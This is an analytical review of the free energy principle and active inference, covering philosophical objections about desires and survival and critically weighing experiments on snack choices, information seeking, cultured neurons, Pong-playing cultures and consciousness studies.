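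In this version of the theory, more motivated people judge their own condition less accurately. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept such a trade-off, and they cite evidence that depressed people are more realistic and less motivated. They also say that predictions about the position of one's own body have a special role in producing movement, which might confine the error to beliefs about where one's limbs are. If it doesn't, people who badly want to be warm should overestimate their own temperature, which can be tested.

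Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebo experiments in which confidently expecting relief reduced responses to pain as far down as the spinal cord. These experiments are good evidence that expectations affect the body. But expecting a treatment to hurt can make the pain worse, which patients don't want, so an expectation can have its effect whether or not it matches a desire.

Predicting an outcome sometimes motivates people to prevent it. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out, so she takes less cash and asks friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfilled themselves as the theory describes, her prediction should make her drink more.

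One proposal is that certain predictions resist all evidence, so a thirsty person has to drink because she can't stop predicting that she will. Sun and Firestone discuss this proposal, drawing on work by Yon and colleagues on "stubborn" predictions, and use Klein's arguments against it. People refuse water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting for religious reasons. A prediction with an exception for every such case would only list what people do, and the exception for religious fasts could not be innate because people have to learn about them.

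In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, Klein (2020) adds that correcting errors can be too slow. He notes that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", only errors. Correcting them can take many rounds, as when a parent offers a toddler one food after another and learns only that each is wrong. An animal that sees a lion coming doesn't have time for this. The brain could send richer error signals, but these would cancel the reduction in communication that made the theory attractive. The argument counts against some process theories but not against the bare principle.

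The planning versions of active inference offer a good reply to most of these objections, because they use separate distributions for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Suppose the woman going out thinks she has a 70% chance of drinking too much if she takes plenty of cash and a 30% chance if she takes a little. She prefers not drinking too much by 2 nats. Taking less cash then lowers her expected free energy by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 nats, leaving aside any information she might gain. So she takes less cash because she predicts that she might drink too much and prefers not to.

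*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that adding preferences to an active inference model changes which state has the lowest free energy. In a laboratory task where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, a modeller can reasonably assume they have no preference about the direction. In ordinary life people do have preferences, and the modeller has to include them.

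This reply defends the models, but it requires giving up the claim that made the theory seem radical. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that desires and predictions are not essentially different. In the planning versions, they are two distributions that the modeller sets independently, much as an economist sets utilities and probabilities. The bare principle has only the steady-state distribution, which would have to represent both desires and predictions.

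Schwarz explains that we can't infer what agents want from the free energy principle because what is typical of an animal can differ from what is desirable for it. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die young, but the offspring don't try to die. Animals also go to great lengths to mate, even when mating is rare. If a male beetle spends 60% of his life resting and 0.1% mating, resting has a surprisal of 0.5 nats and mating 6.9. If those frequencies were his preferences, and the precision parameter γ were 1, he would turn down an available mate 600 times for every time he accepted one.

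A defender could say that the relevant frequency is how often the beetle mates when a female is present, which might be 90%. This correction is sensible, but we can make it only because we already know what male beetles do when they meet females.

### Where preferences come from

If the principle doesn't supply preferences, they must come from elsewhere. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says that natural selection provides some prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, and that an animal learns others from experience. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, goes further and suggests that natural selection itself minimises free energy by improving the form of the models that organisms embody.

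Natural selection plausibly shapes what animals prefer, but it doesn't make them prefer whatever is common. Niko Tinbergen found that newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, though no parent's bill looks like that. The chicks' preference makes sense as a rough rule that worked well enough in the nest, but nobody could have predicted it from how often gulls see red rods.

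Bodily regulation explains a narrower set of wants. It explains thirst and seeking warmth well, but the Homeostatic Room meets every bodily need, so a wish to see friends while in it can't come from bodily regulation. The ascetic and the partygoer may also have the same ideal blood sugar, in which case it wouldn't explain why they want different things.

Learning accounts for more of the differences between people, though exposure alone isn't enough to make something a goal. Someone who has been in pain every day for ten years has learned to expect it but would still like it to stop. Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that the innate expectation of a healthy body has kept its high precision. That may be true, but it means something other than experience determines which expectations become goals. They give a better example of learning, in which experience removes a goal. A child who sees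 herself as brilliant at mathematics discovers that she isn't and gives up the goal.

In a 2018 Slate Star Codex post on Friston, Scott Alexander considered the idea that everything we do might have a single motive, minimising free energy. If this were our only terminal goal, we would want food and company only as means to it, and we should accept any easier means. A pill that made a lonely person expect to be alone would remove the mismatch between her expectations and her life as effectively as a visit from a friend, but most lonely people would presumably prefer the visit.

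Defenders can reply that she judges the pill by her present preferences, under which a future alone is bad however well she predicts it. A planning model would treat the choice this way, and it gives the right answer. But then she wants company for its own sake, and low free energy is the modeller's measure of how well she gets it. Saying that everyone only wants to minimise free energy is then like saying that everyone only wants to get what they want.

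### Is survival a goal?

Survival seems the most likely goal for the free energy principle to imply, since the principle is about things that persist. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization*, which compares Friston with Hegel, describes an organism's goal as keeping its own process going. On this account, the organism never fully achieves the goal, because it must maintain its boundary for as long as it exists.

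However, the argument for the principle assumes that the systems it describes persist. In the 2012 conversation, Friston compares the principle with adaptive fitness and calls it a characterisation of biological systems that exist. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that the tautology is deliberate. It follows that anything that still exists has behaved in ways compatible with persisting, but not that it was trying to persist.

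Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. A biologist can describe a salmon as staying in its usual states until it dies, and can explain the journey by the offspring it produces. But if survival were the salmon's terminal goal, we would expect it to stay in the sea. Martyrs and hunger strikers pose a similar problem for the claim that all people put their own survival first.

The two kinds of woodlouse show how survival can shape behaviour without being any animal's goal. Suppose a garden starts the summer with equal numbers of woodlice that linger in the shade and woodlice that linger in the sun. Each woodlouse has a 1% chance per hour of drying out in the sun and no chance in the shade. After 500 hours, about 37% of those that linger in the shade are alive but only 2% of the others, so about 95% of the survivors linger in the shade.

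No woodlouse has changed its behaviour or started wanting to live. A biologist who knew the two pairs of rates and the risk of drying out could have predicted in the spring which kind would be more common by autumn, and by how much. If she hadn't known the risk of drying out, she could still have calculated the surprisals for each kind, but she would have had no reason to expect either to outlast the other.

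## What experiments have tested

Experimenters who test the free energy principle have each had to add a specific model of the people or neurons in the study. Their results test that model directly, and active inference or the principle only indirectly.

### Snacks and colours

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked whether people want only the outcomes they like best or also want a spread of possible outcomes. Their active inference model scores an option by how much the outcomes it offers differ from those the person prefers.

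Suppose a student likes six snacks equally. One lottery is certain to give her a chocolate bar, and another gives her one of four snacks with equal probability. Both lotteries have the same expected utility, so she would pick each half the time if only utility mattered. But the four-snack lottery has 1.386 nats more entropy, so with γ set to 1, the active inference model predicts that she will choose it 80% of the time.

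Twenty students in Salzburg each made 300 choices between two snack lotteries after at least three and a half hours without food. Each student first rated 18 snacks, and the researchers used the six from the middle of the ranking. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks. At the end, each student received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

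After allowing for expected utility and risk, Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 students tended to prefer higher entropy. This preference was statistically significant for 14 of the 16, but three other students significantly preferred lower entropy.

The researchers then fitted an active inference model and an expected utility model to each student's choices. The table gives the total scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which improve when a model fits the data better and worsen when it has more adjustable numbers. In this table, scores closer to zero are better. Prior precision takes the place of γ and sets how consistently a student follows the model's scores.

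| Prior precision | Active inference | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| Same for every student | −5,171 | −5,167 |

Active inference did much better when precision could vary between students, but not when it was the same for everyone. One student accounts for 182 points of its 276-point lead. The researchers' main comparison limited the influence of such outliers and still favoured active inference, which fitted 15 of the 20 students better.

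In trials where the fitted models made clearly different predictions, students' choices matched the active inference model's 75% of the time. The researchers had fitted both models to these same choices, so this was an easier test than predicting new ones.

In a second experiment, without food, nineteen people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in a colour from the set they chose. They still tended to prefer sets with more colours, which is hard to explain by a wish for snacks. But every item in a set was equally likely, so entropy always rose with the number of items, and people may have just liked having more things on the screen.

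Lotteries with unequal probabilities would distinguish between the two explanations. A lottery that gives one snack 97% of the time and three others 1% each has an entropy of 0.168 nats, compared with 0.693 for a lottery with two equally likely snacks. If people like all the snacks equally, active inference predicts that they will prefer the lottery with two snacks, while a taste for more items would lead them to prefer the one with four.

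Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the students as keeping their options open, which is a little misleading because a student who picked four snacks didn't get to choose among them later. If students had been given that choice, even one who cared only about utility would have had a reason to want more snacks on the list.

They grant that an economist could add a bonus for entropy to a utility model by hand, but they claim that active inference requires it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) treats surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation rather than a rival to it, which seems a fair reading of the snack experiment. The experiment tested one rule for choosing actions, not the free energy principle itself, which would still have applied if all 20 students had preferred the certain chocolate bar.

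### Paying for information

More recent experiments have given people something to learn. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people played 120 rounds of an apple-collecting game while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The left path always gave six apples, while the right path gave between zero and twelve, depending on whether the round was good or bad. In some rounds, players could give a ranger one apple to find out which it was.

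Most players chose to ask, and the active inference model fitted their choices better than two models of learning from reward. But asking would also benefit a player who wanted only apples. The right path gave 9.6 apples on average in good rounds and 2.4 in bad ones. Once a player knew this, she could ask, take the right path only in good rounds, and average (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples a round, compared with 6 without asking.

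A higher price for the ranger's information would make a better test. The information is worth 1.8 apples to someone who knows the payouts, so a player who still paid two apples for it would be valuing it for more than the extra apples it could bring.

The rival models were also quite weak. Zhang and colleagues call them basic, and neither had an adjustable bonus for information. The active inference model had separate adjustable weights for reward and for reducing two kinds of uncertainty. The scoring penalised extra weights, so the model didn't win just by having more of them. But because the weights could vary, a nat of information no longer had to count exactly as much as a nat of preference. A reward model with its own information bonus might have done equally well.

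Zhang and colleagues present the complete class theorem as a strength of Bayesian models, but the theorem also makes a good fit weak evidence unless the same priors predict something else. Their model failed to capture that players occasionally took the right path late in the game, even when they knew it was a bad round. The researchers suggest that the players had forgotten the payouts and were checking them again.

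The brain recordings are also inconclusive. When players chose a path, expected free energy correlated with estimated activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, part of the frontal cortex. So did the reward term alone, which is one component of expected free energy. To show that this area tracks expected free energy as a whole, the researchers would need to find that the sum predicts its activity better than the separate terms do.

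Models that don't use free energy can also describe how people explore. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) reanalysed data from a game in which people chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The best-fitting reward models combined a preference for uncertain options with some random exploration.

The choice of comparison models matters in other studies too. In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024), people made two decisions at once and had to work out which decision had produced which reward. Three of the four alternatives to the surprise-minimising model were versions of it with the inference mechanism switched off. Outperforming them can show that people use some mechanism of this kind, but a model that solved the problem differently might still perform better.

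*Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (2024) used a fairer design, comparing seven reinforcement learning models with eight active inference models. With several models of each kind, either approach is less likely to do worse only because the researchers chose a poor version of it.

### Neurons that separate two signals

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested a process theory directly on neurons. They grew cortical cells from rat embryos on dishes with 64 electrodes and delivered electrical pulses through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources, each switched on or off at random, determined the pulses. Sixteen of these electrodes followed source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 otherwise, and the other sixteen did the reverse.

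The problem is like telling two speakers apart when every microphone picks up both. A pulse on one of the first half of the electrodes raises the probability that source 1 is on from 50% to 87.5%. An ideal observer would combine the evidence from all 32 electrodes.

Each culture received the same sequence of 256 stimulations in each of 100 sessions. Some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are involved in many kinds of learning, partly prevented this.

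Isomura's group had seen such learning before. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) described its results as "entirely consistent with the free-energy principle". Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, compared recorded responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. By 2023 the researchers accepted that such a comparison isn't enough, because the principle can arguably describe any data. So they tried to predict how the neurons would learn.

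They modelled each culture as a simple network in which two groups of neurons add up weighted inputs. They then found a cost function that the network's activity reduces, and showed it is equivalent to the variational free energy of a particular generative model, apart from terms they treated as negligible. In this model, the neurons' activity represents beliefs about the sources, and the connection strengths represent beliefs about how the sources produce pulses. The firing thresholds represent the prior probability that a source is on.

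The researchers assumed that the connections change in a way that reduces the same cost function. They used data from only the first ten sessions to predict the connections and responses in the other 90. The error in the predicted connections stayed below 4%, and the researchers say they predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session.

These predictions could have failed, because activity and learning might not have reduced the same function. But the 4% error is less impressive than it looks, since it compares two outputs of the model. The researchers estimated the connection strengths by fitting the network model to the neurons' firing.

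The predicted responses are better evidence, since the researchers recorded real responses to compare them with. But every session used the same stimuli, so even a forecast that assumed no further learning would have got some responses right. To judge the 80% accuracy, we would need to compare it with the accuracy of that forecast, and ideally with that of another learning rule fitted to the same ten sessions. Isomura and colleagues argue that the simplest alternative rules, which strengthen connections between neurons that fire together, can't separate the sources at all.

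They also used drugs to test whether excitability acts as a prior. In simulations, the network learned well when its prior probability that a source was on matched the true value of 0.5, but badly when the prior was 0.2 or 0.8. Diazepam, which made the cultures less excitable, and bicuculline, which made them more excitable, both impaired learning.

This fits the model, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn badly when they are too quiet or too excitable. A more distinctive test would be to keep the sources on 80% of the time. If bicuculline gives a culture a prior near 0.8, a treated culture should then learn better than an untreated one.

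The 2025 review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this series of experiments strong evidence for predictive processing in cultures. The 2023 results support a particular network model of how these neurons learn, but they would support predictive processing over other accounts only if that model made better predictions than the models from those accounts.

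### Neurons that play Pong

Isomura's cultures could not change the pulses they received. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) gave their cultures that ability in the DishBrain experiment, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Pulses on eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simulated game of Pong, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a brief, regular burst of pulses after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable pulses after a miss.

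Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid unpredictable input and so get better at hitting the ball. In the main experiment, they compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. The controls included dishes without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball, and a paddle driven by computer noise. Only the human and mouse cultures that received the game's signals had significantly longer rallies in the later period. The human cells began worse than most of the controls but finished ahead of all of them.

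A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Some cultures received the original feedback, some received silence instead of the feedback pulses, and for others the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly during play. This is good evidence that the feedback matters and that information about the ball's position isn't enough for the cultures to learn.

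It is less clear that unpredictability made the feedback work. The pulses after a miss lasted 40 times as long as those after a hit and came at a different rate, so the neurons may have been learning to avoid a long disturbance. In 2001, Goran Shahaf and Shimon Marom reported that cultured neurons could learn a response if stimulation stopped whenever the neurons produced it. Learning to avoid stimulation doesn't require the neurons to predict anything.

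An experimenter could compare the two explanations by following each miss with four seconds of regular pulses at the same average rate. If the cultures improved just as much, unpredictability wouldn't be what drives the learning. The silent condition can't separate the two explanations because it removes both the pulses and their unpredictability.

Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity, as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they had predicted, it rose after the unpredictable pulses. But after they adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy was even higher after silence, although the cultures that received silence didn't improve significantly. If entropy is a good stand-in for surprisal and the neurons learn to avoid surprisal, those cultures should have improved at least as much as the ones that received the pulses.

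The researchers reasonably caution that the entropy inside a culture need not follow the entropy of the signals it receives. But then we can't infer much about surprisal from the rise in the culture's entropy after unpredictable pulses either.

Published criticism of the paper has mostly been about its language. In a 2023 letter to the same journal, Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected to its claims of intelligence and sentience. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much less than most people mean by the word. A culture could meet this definition whether it learned to avoid surprisal or to avoid long stimulation.

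A follow-up study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. Such comparisons can show how much practice each needs, but neurons could learn faster than a program without minimising free energy. A better test of the principle would compare its predictions with those of a model in which the culture learns by avoiding stimulation.

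### Seeing and looking

Hodson, Mehta and Smith reviewed the wider evidence in *The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference* (2024). They found modest support for predictive coding, but noted that models without feedback could explain some of the positive results. Most studies of active inference had fitted its models to behaviour to describe differences between people or groups. Few were designed to test the theory against others.

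An international project called INTREPID is trying to compare theories of consciousness. Supporters of three theories, including Friston, have registered their predictions before seeing the results. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe the two experiments that bear most directly on active inference. They derive from the theory the claim that what we are conscious of can change only through active inference, which includes paying attention as well as moving the eyes.

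The experiments use motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a stationary object seems to vanish when a moving pattern surrounds it. In the active condition, participants wait for a face at the side of the screen to vanish, then look at where it was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves to replay an earlier eye movement, so the face crosses the retina in the same way. If active inference helps change what people are aware of, the face should reappear sooner in the active condition.

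The second experiment removes the face as it nears the centre of the participant's gaze. The researchers vary how early this happens to measure how much of an approach people need before they notice the face. They expect people to notice it under harder conditions when people move their own eyes. Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena are running both experiments, with a target of 55 participants. They were still collecting data in December 2025.

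Robinson and colleagues say that no difference in the first experiment, or a difference in the wrong direction, would be strong evidence against their theory. But they say it may be impossible to stop all active inference without making someone unconscious. Anyone who becomes aware of something while keeping her eyes still might have shifted her attention, so it is hard to see what would refute the claim that active inference is necessary. The experiments instead test the weaker claim that less active inference makes changes in awareness slower or less likely.

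The two rival theories are integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together, and neurorepresentationalism, another predictive processing theory. Neither holds that action is necessary for a change in awareness. Their supporters predict either no difference or a difference in the same direction, but with less confidence.

Suppose the active inference theorists are 90% confident that the face will reappear sooner in the active condition, and supporters of a rival theory are 60% confident. If it does, the odds shift towards active inference by a factor of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, because both groups expected it. If it doesn't, the odds shift towards the rival theory by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

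A positive result would also have an ordinary explanation. Attention moves to a new place just before the eyes do, so people may notice the face sooner because they are already attending to that spot. Robinson and colleagues would count this shift of attention as active inference, but other theories could accept that it happens without calling it that.

The project includes other experiments designed around the rival theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of integrated information theory's prediction that differences in the brain's connections should distort the space people see, even where there is no neural activity. The researchers plan to combine the results of all the experiments, giving more weight to predictions the theorists made with more confidence.

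It may still be difficult to tell the theories apart by recording brain activity. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which Φ, the central quantity of integrated information theory, correlated at 0.879 with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new evidence moves a belief. If the two quantities usually rise and fall together, a recording that supports one theory will often support the other.

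### How credit and blame travel

Suppose a neuroscientist thinks there is a 50% chance that active inference correctly describes how people choose in some task. If it does, exactly one of five equally likely models is right. If it doesn't, each model still has a 10% chance of being right, because another theory might also allow it. The table shows how confident she should be in active inference after various results, assuming each experiment settles whether the model it tests is right.

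| Result | Probability that active inference is right |
|---|---|
| No experiment yet | 50% |
| One model fails | 47% |
| Four models fail | 25% |
| All five models fail | 0% |
| One model succeeds | 67% |

One failed model is weak evidence against active inference. Several failures are stronger evidence, but only because the neuroscientist listed the models beforehand. If supporters can add a sixth model whenever the first five fail, the failures never count against active inference.

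How much a success supports a theory also depends on the other theories. If the successful model had also had a 20% chance under those theories, her confidence would have stayed at 50%. A reward model with an information bonus can make the same predictions about choices as an active inference model, in which case a success may add very little support for active inference. No row of the table supports or counts against the free energy principle, because it is compatible with all five models and with their rivals.

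A similar problem affects Isomura's culture experiments, where the cost function and the free energy are, for practical purposes, the same function. A neuroscientist could have made the same predictions from the cost function without knowing the free energy principle. The successful predictions therefore support the assumption both approaches share, that activity and learning reduce the same function.

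The idea of treating the firing thresholds as priors, and testing this with drugs, came from the free energy description. This counts in favour of the principle as a source of ideas, the kind of fruitfulness Millidge asks for. Isomura and colleagues make the stronger claim that the results validate the principle in this setting. But if the predictions had failed, they could have blamed the network model rather than the principle.

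A dispute about attention shows how a theory can go unrefuted when evidence seems to contradict it. Marisa Carrasco's experiments had shown that a faint pattern of stripes looks higher in contrast when people attend to it without moving their eyes. The philosophers Ned Block and Susanna Siegel argued in 2013 that predictive processing makes the wrong prediction here. They reasoned that, under the theory, the extra contrast should be unexpected and so produce a prediction error, which the brain should then correct, removing the effect.

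Hohwy replied that they had left out the theory's account of attention. In the theory, attending to something means expecting precise signals from it, which gives prediction errors about it more influence. The brain then explains the stronger error by inferring that the stripes have a higher contrast. This answers the objection, but the effect was already known, so explaining it is less impressive than predicting it would have been.

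Block and Siegel also complained that predictive processing offers no distinctive explanation of such findings. Attention can shrink a neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds, and they suggested that predictive processing would have to borrow an existing explanation for this. Hohwy sketched an explanation based on predictive processing itself. If a neuron receives error signals from ten smaller areas and attention strengthens the signals from two at the expense of the other eight, the neuron will respond mainly to those two.

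He conceded that his theory may explain less of the evidence about attention than a specialised theory does. But he argued that it also explains perception and action, and that it suggests new questions, such as whether we move by withdrawing attention from where our limbs are. This breadth would be stronger support for the theory if someone measured how attention changes precision in a visual task and then used the result to predict how the same person moves.

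The account of attention can also make a different prediction from the idea that attention simply boosts contrast. In the simplest version of the account, the brain averages what it expects with what it senses, and attention gives more weight to the senses. Suppose the stripes have a contrast of 22%, and the brain normally weights expectation and the senses equally but, with attention, gives the senses three times the weight of the expectation.

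| Expected contrast | Apparent contrast without attention | Apparent contrast with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 19% |
| 40% | 31% | 26.5% |

Attention should make stripes look stronger if people expect faint ones, but it should make the same stripes look fainter if people expect bold ones, perhaps after seeing many of them. If attention were a simple boost, the stripes would look stronger either way.

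If attention always made the stripes look stronger, this version of the account would be wrong. A defender could keep the rest of predictive coding and switch to a version in which attention also increases the signal itself. But that version would predict the same result as the simple boost, so the experiment could no longer favour it over Carrasco's explanation.
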